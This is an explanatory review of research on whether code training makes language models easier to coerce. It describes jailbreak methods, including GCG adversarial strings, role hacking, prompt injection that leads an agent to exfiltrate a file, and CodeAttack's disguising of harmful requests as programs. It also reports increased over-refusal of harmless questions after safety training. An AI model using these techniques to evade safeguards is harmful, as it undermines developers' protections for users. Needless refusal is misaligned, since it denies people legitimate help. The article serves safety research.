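# Does training on source code make language models easier to coerce?

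## What does it mean to coerce a language model, and how could code training matter?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages but also from source code. They include code partly because people want models that can program, and partly because many developers think it improves reasoning in general. But Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* that training on code also helps attackers push a model into output that its developer had trained it not to produce. Testing this suspicion requires a clear definition of "easier to coerce", because the phrase can mean several things. It also requires ruling out other explanations, because a model can look easier to coerce for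 reasons unrelated to code.

### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers call the makeup of that corpus the data mixture. Many companies keep theirs secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the full mixture for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The 6.89% is the model's code share, the percentage of pretraining tokens that are source code.

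The Olmo team chose the share of code deliberately. Code made up only about 1.5% of the text they had collected, and they repeated it roughly three times to reach the final figure. To set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They did not consider refusal, which is unsurprising because a model at this stage has had no safety training.

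A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies, and then use preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

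Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It is fairly modest in open recipes. For example, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, mixed three public safety datasets into the fine-tuning examples and then ran preference training. Pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text, so a model can gain abilities that its safety training never covered. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this failure mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*.

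### Refusal, jailbreak, coercion

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, usually by changing the request's form but not its aim. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only type into a chat window and cannot see the model's internals. They sorted the replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. The unclear group, which is important to the question about code, included replies from models that had not understood the request.

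Coercion, the wider term, means getting a model, through its input alone, to produce any output that its developer or operator trained or told it not to produce. Geiping and colleagues made models reveal an operator's hidden instructions, give users a link the attacker chose, and keep generating text without stopping. Some of that output is harmless in itself. This definition excludes retraining a model on harmful examples, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts as a jailbreak.

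Researchers measure coercion with an easily misread number, the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts in which the model produces the forbidden output. The judge of whether an attempt succeeded may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Many studies count an attack as successful if any one of K responses to a request passes the judge. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p = 0.01, the same model gives a success rate of 1% with one response and about 60% with ninety (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that reported rates of 89% for an attack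 with 392 chances per request and 31% for an attack with one.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less widely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under one that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help for an attacker.

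### Where code enters training

Developers can include code at three stages of training. The first is pretraining, including the short final phase that many developers now call midtraining. For Olmo 3, that phase used 100 billion tokens, which the team chose partly to improve programming. Developers can also continue training an existing general model on a large amount of additional code, as Meta did with Llama 2 to build the code-specialised model Code Llama. The third stage is post-training, when a model imitates solutions to programming problems or receives a reward for writing programs that work.

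The effect of code training may depend on whether it comes before or after safety training. Code in the pretraining mixture comes before, so it can only affect the model that safety training starts from. Coding practice late in post-training may come after the model has learned to refuse, and could weaken its refusals. This could happen even with harmless data, since the survey by Yi and colleagues reports that fine-tuning on mostly benign examples can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a higher code share in pretraining, and vice versa. Olmo 3, like most current assistants, was trained on code at both stages, so testing only the finished model cannot separate their effects.

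### Three claims in one question

The title question runs together at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that training on code may teach a model to read input formats, such as programs, structured data and encodings, that its safety examples do not cover. Attackers would then have more ways in, even if the model still refused plain requests as firmly as before. To test this, researchers would give the same harmful requests to models trained on different shares of code, once in ordinary prose and once as programming tasks. If the claim is right, the gap in success rates between the two formats should widen as the share of code rises. A high success rate for code-formatted requests in a single model would not be enough evidence, since safety training that consists mostly of prose might leave such a gap whatever the share of code.

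A much stronger claim is that training on code makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever the format. A good test is to make undisguised harmful requests in plain English and see whether models with more code in their training comply more often.

Finally, code may simply make models more capable, so that they understand more attacks and give more usable answers. Any other data that improved the model as much would then have the same effect. There is decent evidence that capability works this way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, wrapped multiple-choice biology and science questions in 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost on average 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose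 because a stronger model could read ciphers that Haiku could not. The study did not vary how much code the models were trained on, so it supports the link from capability to usable answers but does not show how much of that capability comes from code.

Greater capability can also make a model harder to coerce. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) relates attack success to the gap in benchmark scores between attacker and target, and predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve. So even if training on code makes models more capable, the net effect could be to make them easier or harder to coerce.

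### A decomposition

A small formula helps to keep the claims apart. It comes from no published study and serves here only as bookkeeping:

success = u × (1 − r) × c

Here u is the chance that the model understands the request, r is the chance that it refuses a request it understands, and c is the chance that its answer is usable, given that it understood and did not refuse. The three need not be independent, because each is measured only over attempts that passed the earlier steps. The formula does assume that a model cannot give a usable answer to a request it has not understood, which seems safe when the answer is more than a yes or no.

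The most similar published measure is the scoring rule that Souly, Lu and colleagues proposed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). It gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by the average of how specific and how convincing it is, so the score reflects both willingness and ability but has no separate term for understanding. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) isolates something close to c by considering only attacks that got past the refusal and measuring how much of its normal usefulness the model loses under them.

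Suppose an attacker sends the same encoded request to two models, with invented numbers.

| | Understands (u) | Refuses once it understands (r) | Usable answer (c) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Strong model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The strong model refuses three times as large a share of the requests it understands, yet the attack succeeds against it nearly twice as often. The weak model's score is low mostly because it fails to decode the request. The strong model had the better safety training, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude the opposite.

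If the judge instead counts every reply without an explicit refusal as a success, and a model never refuses a request it doesn't understand, the success rate becomes 1 − u × r. That is 94% for the weak model and 43% for the strong one, which reverses the ranking even though the replies are the same. The translation attack that scored 96.0% and 2.7% is a real example of this effect.

The format claim predicts that more code training raises u for programs and encodings, while r stays low there. The claim about a general tendency predicts a lower r everywhere. The capability claim predicts higher u and c, and allows r to stay the same or rise. Plain prose is a useful control because u is close to 1 for any competent assistant, so a difference between models must come from r or c.

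Researchers can also remove the effect of r. Souly and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety fine-tuning, and applied the same disguises to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. The models had little to refuse in either test, so any drop in quality had to come from understanding or from the answer itself. The disguises that best defeated refusals in other models tended to reduce quality the most. A similar test on models trained on different shares of code would show directly whether code reduces that loss.

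### Why two models are not enough

Attacking two existing models, one trained on a lot of code and one on little, cannot show that code caused any difference in how easily they are coerced. Models from different developers usually also differ in size, corpus, post-training and safety data. A code-specialised model and its parent are a closer match, but the specialised model has also had more training in total, and its developers may have given it different safety training.

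Chance affects how easily a model can be jailbroken more than one might expect. Chang and colleagues took 25 data mixtures and pretrained three models on each, changing only the random seed. They then gave every model the same safety training with the examples in two different orders, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. The margins are wide (12% to 70% for the mixture), but data clearly can matter. Still, about half of the variation came from the random seed and the order of the examples, which researchers would not usually think to report.

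Which attacks work varies even more between training runs. When two models were pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. So if a code-formatted attack works on one model but not another, the seed alone could explain the difference. These models were small, and larger ones may vary less, but that can't be assumed.

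The choice of judge can also affect comparisons between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports an apparent gap between two closely related models, Llama-3-8B at 16.8% and Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%, under a judge that applied fixed rules. Under a judge that assessed the content of the replies, the figures were 17.2% and 18.4%. Chouldechova and colleagues explain how this can happen even with a decent judge. In their example, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the replies from each, but it errs in different directions on the two, so the expected rates are 46% and 60%. This is a problem for research on code because a judge built for prose may well misread answers written as programs.

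A data ablation avoids much of this problem. Researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one part of the data, so a consistent difference between them must come from that part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a small ablation in which the developers trained four branches of a single model that had already seen 1.2 trillion tokens. Each branch received another 10 billion tokens of a mathematics-heavy mixture, a balanced mixture, the balanced mixture with added code, or code alone. Only the balanced mixture with added code improved every benchmark, while code alone was the one option that brought no substantial improvement.

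That experiment served to choose a mixture for capability. To draw conclusions about coercion, researchers would have to give every branch the same safety training, repeat each branch with several seeds, and check the judge separately on prose and on code. Doing this from the start of pretraining takes a lot of compute. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain on up to 1,024 processors, and a proper ablation needs many runs, so researchers have good reason to use small models or just compare finished models.

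## Where does the claim come from, and what did the first study show?

The claim goes back to February 2024, when Geiping and colleagues attacked a range of chat models. They used an automatic search to find the inputs, most of which read as gibberish. In their abstract, they wrote that many of the attacks "stem from the practice of pre-training LLMs with coding capabilities". They also blamed "glitch tokens", oddities in a model's vocabulary. They mainly wanted to show that attackers can make a model do much more than answer harmful questions, and the remark about code came from studying the inputs that worked.

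### An automatic search for inputs

The attacker picks an output, and the search looks for a string x, built from an allowed set of tokens X, that makes the model likely to produce it. The search tries to minimize the average loss over many sample conversations, where the loss is low when the model gives the chosen output a high probability. Averaging over conversations yields strings that also work in conversations the search never used.

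Geiping and colleagues mostly used an existing search algorithm called GCG, which needs access to the model's weights. An attacker with that access is much stronger than someone typing into a chat window, although the strings GCG finds sometimes work on other models too. Their usual target was LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Attacking it took little compute, and Meta had tuned it extensively for safety.

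Some of the chosen outputs were harmless, such as a fixed series of digits or the abstract of the paper itself. Others were closer to real abuse, like leaking an operator's hidden instructions or promising a customer a refund the operator had forbidden. The researchers also found strings that ended a conversation at once, and one that raised the average reply length from 128 to 6,019 tokens.

The study's success rates measure how much of the target text appeared in the model's replies, averaged over 50 samples for each string. A rate of 70% for leaked instructions means that the replies matched about 70% of the hidden text on average, not that seven attempts in ten worked. The researchers knew the target text word for word, so they did not need a judge to decide what counted as harmful.

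### What the strings looked like

The search repeatedly found the same tokens. On LLaMA-2-7b-chat, these included square brackets and other punctuation, a fragment of the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, and the name of a website that hosts JavaScript libraries. Strings that made a model swear often contained what looked like commands from a typesetting language or a web server's settings. Strings that made a model leak its instructions often contained terms that the researchers linked to repetition in code.

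Geiping and colleagues called this strategy reprogramming. In their view, models treat code as a separate domain where other rules apply. A model that refuses to swear in conversation may still complete a fake command whose result is a swear word, because it follows the program's logic instead of its safety training. If they are right, this is a case of mismatched generalization. Requests written by hand in the form of code rely on the same idea.

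This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from how the strings and replies looked. They did not examine the model's internal activity to check whether it processed the strings as programs. Many strings also contained things that have little to do with code, such as German, Russian or Chinese words, or direct orders to write or repeat something. The refund attacks often named imaginary people, which the researchers read as appeals to authority.

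### Unclosed brackets and confused speakers

A chat model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as a single stream of text, with special markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. Geiping and colleagues found strings that seemed to blur these boundaries, and called the effect role hacking. Some strings resembled the markers themselves. Others left a bracket or quotation mark open. The model would then begin its reply with the unwanted text, close the bracket, and often return to normal behavior. After swearing, one model's output included a question about why the user was saying that, as if the user had written the words.

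Code is an obvious place for a model to learn that an open bracket needs closing, but it can also learn this from mathematics and ordinary prose. The researchers distinguished role hacking from reprogramming, and one string made only of non-Latin tokens seemed to work mainly by role hacking, without any programming commands.

There is now much better evidence that models confuse speakers, and it does not depend on code. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, who the model takes to be the speaker of a piece of text. They used identical web text inside different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text, depending on the model.

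This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. To test the role of style in another attack, Ye and colleagues took injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning and rewrote it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The style they removed was that of prose reasoning, not of programs, so unclosed brackets may be just one of many cues that mislead a model about who is speaking. A model trained without code could well have the same weakness.

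### Taking the code tokens away

Geiping and colleagues came closest to testing the role of code when they restricted which tokens their search could use. By default, it could use 25,420 of the model's 32,000 tokens, all made of ASCII characters (the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols). They then removed all brackets, dots and keywords such as "insert", which left 24,021. This made it harder to get the model to leak its instructions, but still possible.

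They also tried quite different sets of tokens. The table gives the results for individual strings that made LLaMA-2-7b-chat leak its instructions, but only the direction of the result for the set without code tokens.

| Tokens the search could use | Size of the set | Overlap with the hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII (default) | 25,420 | 69% and 73% (two strings) |
| ASCII without code tokens | 24,021 | lower than the default |
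| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63% |

The smaller number of tokens can't explain why removing code made leaks harder, because the non-alphabetic set did better than the default with less than a tenth as many tokens. The removed tokens must have helped in some way, but the test can't show how, because the restriction weakened both proposed mechanisms at once. Without brackets, a string can't look much like a program or leave a bracket open to confuse the model about who is speaking. The restriction also removed ordinary full stops.

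Among the other sets, non-alphabetic strings caused leaks without containing any programming keywords, so keywords aren't needed, although symbols might be. The Chinese strings had neither keywords nor symbols, and the one in the table still did nearly as well as the default strings. It includes words for writing out an earlier message, so it may have worked more like a garbled request than a program. These are results for single strings, though, and chance plays a large part. Another string from the default set reached 90% on a different collection of instructions.

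The results were very different for the forbidden refund, where a string of non-alphabetic tokens succeeded only 10% of the time and one made of words succeeded 100% of the time. The word string was also much longer and included a few terms that programmers use, such as "filename", so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words. But it suggests that the most useful tokens depend on what the attacker wants. Getting a refund requires persuading the model, and symbols alone seem to be bad at that.

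Geiping and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about all the strategies they had identified: "we see no evidence that they are necessary". This is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that many attacks stem from training on code. If they do, attacks that avoid code should be much harder to find, but in these experiments they were at most somewhat harder to find.

### Glitch tokens as a rival explanation

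Developers usually set a model's vocabulary before training it, and they may build that vocabulary from different text than they train the model on. A string that is common in the vocabulary text can then get its own token but hardly ever appear in the training text. The model learns almost nothing about such a token and can behave strangely when its input contains one. In 2023, Cooper and Watkins described this problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Many of the tokens they found made GPT-3 give varying replies to the same input, even at a setting that should have made its output repeatable.

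Geiping and colleagues came across similar tokens in Llama 2 because the search kept selecting them, and they listed five. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) later gave independent support, using an automatic method for detecting such tokens. It tested 639 candidates in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and confirmed 20 as under-trained, including two of those five.

If glitch tokens explained the attacks, the remedy would be easy. Developers could remove the offending entries from the vocabulary, or build it from better text, and keep all the code in the training data. Glitch tokens do overlap with code, since two of the five strings come from programming. One is the name of a Java toolkit and the other is part of a setting for web links. But a glitch token is a sign that the model was trained on too little of some kind of text, so more training on code should, if anything, make strings like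 these two less likely to be glitch tokens.

Newer vocabularies may still have the problem. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) flags 4.88% of GPT-OSS-120B's vocabulary and 3.87% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's as possible glitch tokens, including a string from a programming tool. The lowest-scoring candidates in GPT-OSS-120B are empty reserved entries, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how many tokens would help an attacker.

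Glitch tokens can't fully explain the weakness either. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding a single space to the end of a model's conversation template was enough to make open models answer harmful requests. Many of the tokens that had this effect are very common. The study traces the effect to the contexts in which those tokens appeared during pretraining. Geiping and colleagues also attributed the weakness to pretraining data, but here it comes from ordinary spacing and punctuation rather than from code in particular.

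### From the strings to the training data

Geiping and colleagues attacked several other models, including larger versions of Llama 2, but did not compare models trained with and without code. The search returns whatever tokens work on the model it is given. On a model trained without code, brackets and commands might do nothing, and the search might find other tokens that worked just as well. The results with Chinese characters make this a real possibility.

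They argued for a link to training but did not measure it. In the conclusion they noted that web data mixes a lot of code with ordinary language and that developers want models to learn both, so the problem "appears hard to resolve". A model with no knowledge of programs presumably can't be tricked into completing one, so the argument is reasonable for that kind of attack. It doesn't establish whether a model without that knowledge would be any harder to coerce overall.

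The paper also appeared at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with a more careful abstract. In that version, Geiping and colleagues highlight the tendency of attacks to control a model "by coercing it to simulate code" and drop the statement about pretraining. The new wording is much closer to what the experiments could support, though it isn't a retraction.

### Later analyses of the same kind of attack

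A list of frequent tokens means little unless we know how common those tokens are in ordinary text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, including Geiping, provided that baseline in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text from seven sources, including Reddit and a code collection called StarCoder. They could then trace the token pairs in successful jailbreaks to the sources where those pairs occur.

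The results are mixed. In an appendix covering six models, Boreiko and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks from both GCG and a random-search method "rely on the code data for most of the models". But they also found that on Llama-2-7b, the model behind most of the original evidence, GCG used pairs from code significantly less than their share of the corpus would predict, and pairs from Reddit significantly more. They describe GCG's mix of sources as close to the corpus's on four of the six models, including Llama-2-7b. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "rely" means only that a good part of the pairs came from code, which would be true of almost any text that resembled the corpus.

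The method also has limits. Boreiko and colleagues allowed only attacks that passed a filter against improbable token pairs, which may have excluded some of the strangest code-like strings. They also traced the pairs to a public corpus, which may differ from the data each model's developer used. Their results are better evidence than a list of frequent tokens, but they describe the attacks without explaining what causes the weakness.

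In the same study, GCG worked less well on a newer model, while the random search worked better. Without the filter, GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7b on 36% of 300 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8b on 10%, as judged by a language model trained for the task. The random search's success rate rose from 82% to 97%. The researchers suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish. If so, GCG results on Llama 2 may not carry over to later models.

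Two studies of how such strings work inside newer models give explanations that don't involve code. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than 1,000 strings that GCG found for Gemma 2, a Google model. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest on 20–60%. Their effect depended heavily on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. When the researchers stopped the last tokens before the reply from drawing on the string, many jailbreaks failed.

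*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares models' internal activity just before the reply, with and without a GCG string. The strings consistently shifted this activity towards concepts such as producing harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards a concept labelled as fulfilling requests written in cipher. That model may handle the gibberish strings partly as encoded messages, but the experiment did not test whether it learned this from code.

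## Why do refusals learned in prose fail on requests written as code?

An attacker can exploit code without an automatic search, by writing a harmful request as a programming task. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tried this on eight assistants and got harmful answers from all of them. Two of them had complied with none of 50 sample requests in plain text. Researchers have proposed three explanations for such failures, and code training is the direct cause in only one.

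### Three explanations and what they predict

Wei and colleagues proposed two of the explanations in 2023. One is mismatched generalization, which means that a model can read kinds of text that its safety training doesn't cover. If that training is mostly in prose, the model should be more likely to comply with harmful requests the further they are from the safety examples, until it can no longer read them. Wei and colleagues expected this problem to be worse in larger models, which can read more formats. GPT-4, for example, followed some encoded requests that GPT-3.5 could not understand.

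Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues tested this by sending 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and reading the replies themselves. When the attack dictated an agreeable opening for the reply, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked 25% of the time, and the opposite instructions never worked. If this explanation is right, a model may recognize that a request is harmful and still comply.

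Ren and colleagues suggested that a model trained on a lot of code learns that unfinished programs should be finished, and may put this ahead of safety. The suspicion that more code makes models easier to coerce depends heavily on this third idea, because code has no special role in the other two.

| Explanation | Most dangerous requests | Does the model recognize the harm? | Effect of more code in pretraining |
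|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Far from the safety examples but still readable | Perhaps not | Indirect, through the formats it can read |
| Competing objectives | Those where refusing conflicts most with other training | Probably | None in particular |
| Code completion | Those most like the code it has seen | Probably | A stronger urge to complete |

More than one of these could be true at once.

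### The CodeAttack results

Ren and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and rewrote each as an unfinished Python program whose completion would contain the answer. Each model got one attempt per request. GPT-4 judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human raters 95% of the time. The researchers tried three formats, ranked by how much the request still looked like prose.

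| Model | Closest to prose | Intermediate | Furthest from prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The abstract reports a success rate above 80% for all models, but this counts only the most effective format for each model, and even then GPT-4-0613 is at exactly 80%.

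The averages rise steadily, which seems to fit mismatched generalization, but individual models behave quite differently. Between the intermediate format and the one furthest from prose, success rose by about 50 points on both versions of GPT-4 and on Claude-2, but fell on the other five models. Ren and colleagues found that the weaker models often misread the hardest format and mistook the first word of the request for the whole task. In the earlier decomposition, u fell, so the attack failed even though the model had not refused.

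The stronger models could evidently read the hardest format, since most of their replies to it gave harmful answers. For these models, the increase must therefore come mostly from fewer refusals, as mismatched generalization predicts. But nobody outside the companies knew what was in the safety data, so distance from prose is only a stand-in for distance from the safety examples.

In smaller experiments on 50 of the requests, the researchers changed one part of the program at a time. When they described the task in actual code instead of prose comments, the success rate rose from 60% to 92% on Claude-1 and from 2% to 24% on Claude-2. It barely changed on GPT-3.5, where it was already above 90%.

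When attempts with comments failed, Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-2 often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one. The models had apparently understood the request and avoided fulfilling it. So safety training can still work on a request inside a program, and the amount of prose around the request seems to matter.

### Does harmless code make the attack stronger?

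Ren and colleagues hypothesized that models tend to complete code, in which case more code should strengthen the tendency. To test this, they put a harmless sorting program in front of the attack. The attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. They call this a significant increase in susceptibility, but 50 requests are too few to support that claim.

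In counts, successes rose from 16 to 21 for GPT-4-1106 and from 18 to 27 for Claude-2. Simple 95% intervals for the change, which treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, both include zero. They run from −9 to +29 points for GPT-4-1106 and from −1 to +37 points for Claude-2.

That calculation is a little too pessimistic, because the same requests were tested with and without the sorting program. At best, adding the program turned some failures into successes and never the reverse. GPT-4-1106 would then have gained five requests and lost none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Claude-2 would have gained nine and lost none, which would occur about 0.4% of the time. The effect on Claude-2 may well be real, but the totals aren't enough to establish it.

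Even a solid increase would be only weak evidence for the code-completion hypothesis. Mismatched generalization predicts the same result, because adding a program also moves the input further from the prose of the safety examples. Distinguishing the two would require a control with an equal amount of harmless text in another unusual format. In one useful control, the researchers put the sorting program in front of plain requests, and neither model complied with any of them. Code in the input is therefore not enough to make the models comply, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a finished sorting program leaves nothing to complete.

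### Rare languages or missing safety examples?

To compare programming languages, Ren and colleagues took the Python attack in the format closest to prose, had GPT-4 translate it into C++ and Go, and tried all three versions on the same 50 requests.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude-1 | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |

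The jump on Claude-2 from 24% in Python to 74% in Go is far too large to be chance. Ren and colleagues attribute it to code corpora containing much less Go than Python. But they also note that C++ is common in those corpora, and it worked almost as well as Go. Rarity therefore fits the results for GPT-4-1106 but not those for Claude-2. The other two models complied so often in Python that there was little room for an increase.

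These results don't fit the code-completion hypothesis well. If training on code makes models more likely to complete it, the effect should be strongest in Python, the language they have seen most. Yet Python was the least effective language for the attack on both models where the choice of language mattered. The results are easier to explain if models fail to refuse wherever their training lacked safety examples. For instance, Anthropic may have trained Claude-2 to refuse some requests written in Python but few in C++. That is a guess, but it would explain why C++, a common language, was nearly as effective as a rare one.

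If this is right, refusals fail because the safety data includes too little code, rather than because of how much code the model has learned. The model would still need enough code training to read the request, but further code training wouldn't necessarily weaken refusals.

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026), a newer comparison, found hardly any difference between languages. It used an automated method that rewrites a code-formatted request after each failure. The method succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B on 96–98% of 50 requests in Python, Julia, Go and Java. Python needed the fewest attempts, averaging 1.18 compared with 1.44 to 1.58 for the others. Success rates this close to 100% leave little room to detect whether one language is more dangerous. Still, rare languages are clearly not always the weak point. A model trained on almost no safety examples in code would presumably be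 about equally weak in all programming languages.

There is also direct evidence that refusals learned in prose transfer badly to code. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on harmful prose requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary conversations. They then attacked the models in several ways and had GPT-4o judge the replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates of three prose attacks fell from 25–66% to 4–9%, but the success rate of CodeAttack, which writes the request as code, rose from 35.0% to 45.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the prose attacks fell from 64–75% to 9–28%, while CodeAttack rose from 41.7% to 50.5%. These are single training runs, so the increases could be noise, but the extra refusal training did not protect against CodeAttack.

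Some refusal training in prose may carry over to code. When Chua and colleagues instead used preference training on another safety dataset, CodeAttack's success rate fell to 15.7% on Llama, though only to 39.7% on Qwen. But the Llama model also refused 49% of the harmless questions in a test of excessive caution, up from 11%, so part of its apparent resistance to code may be a greater tendency to refuse in general.

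### Do models recognize the harm?

The explanations also differ in what should happen inside the model. With missing safety examples, a model might not detect the harm in a program at all. If a tendency to complete code overrides safety, the model should detect the harm but comply anyway.

Researchers usually study refusal by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and they can measure how far the activity on a new prompt lies along it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies one such direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Shifting a model's activity along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it represents the request as harmful. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place,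 so a model can comply with a request it still represents as harmful.

Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in prompts from successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. CodeAttack, which formats requests as code, suppressed both to levels close to those of harmless prompts. Some of the signal returned once the model began to write its answer, but it was much weaker than in the answers to the other attacks.

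This suggests that the models mostly fail to detect the harm until they are already producing it. However, Chua and colleagues derived their directions from prompts and answers in prose, so a weak reading on a program could mean either that the model detects no harm or that it represents harm in code in a way these directions miss. They accept that including such attacks when deriving the directions would be a natural next step. They also looked only at successful attacks, which would tend to exclude prompts where the model detected the harm and refused.

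Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in human languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts in these languages can still be separated along a direction taken from a well-resourced language, although the signal can weaken or shift. It also reports that adding this direction to the model's activations changes whether the model refuses. So a model can carry its notion of harm from one human language to another and still fail to refuse. The results on CodeAttack suggest that less of this notion carries over to code, but the experiments differ too much for a firm comparison.

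Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, avoided the problem of borrowed directions by training new classifiers on 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. They used three models that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples, and which then complied with 97–98% of harmful cybersecurity requests in a separate test. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the classifiers could still use the models' internal activity to rank the pair correctly more than 97% of the time. This shows that information about harmfulness was available in the models, but not that they used it. The harmful requests also asked for malicious code in ordinary language, so the result does not cover requests disguised as programs.

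Liang and colleagues compared 50 code-formatted attacks that worked on Llama-3-8B with 50 that the model refused and 50 harmless pieces of code. From about the middle layers onward, the refused attacks formed a separate group, while the successful ones stayed close to the harmless code. But the researchers defined their refusal direction by the difference between refused attacks and harmless code, so a prompt that the model didn't refuse is bound to score lower on it. The result is consistent with the model failing to recognize harm, but it would look much the same if the model had recognized the harm and not refused.

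In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing a malicious request as an engineering specification pushes a model towards producing code. They gave five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 104 requests for malicious programs, each written both in prose and as a specification. The specifications consistently moved the models' internal activity in a direction associated with producing code rather than explaining or reviewing it. In a control with harmless tasks, activity moved in this direction mostly in response to an instruction to output only code, and hardly at all when the request was laid out in separate fields.

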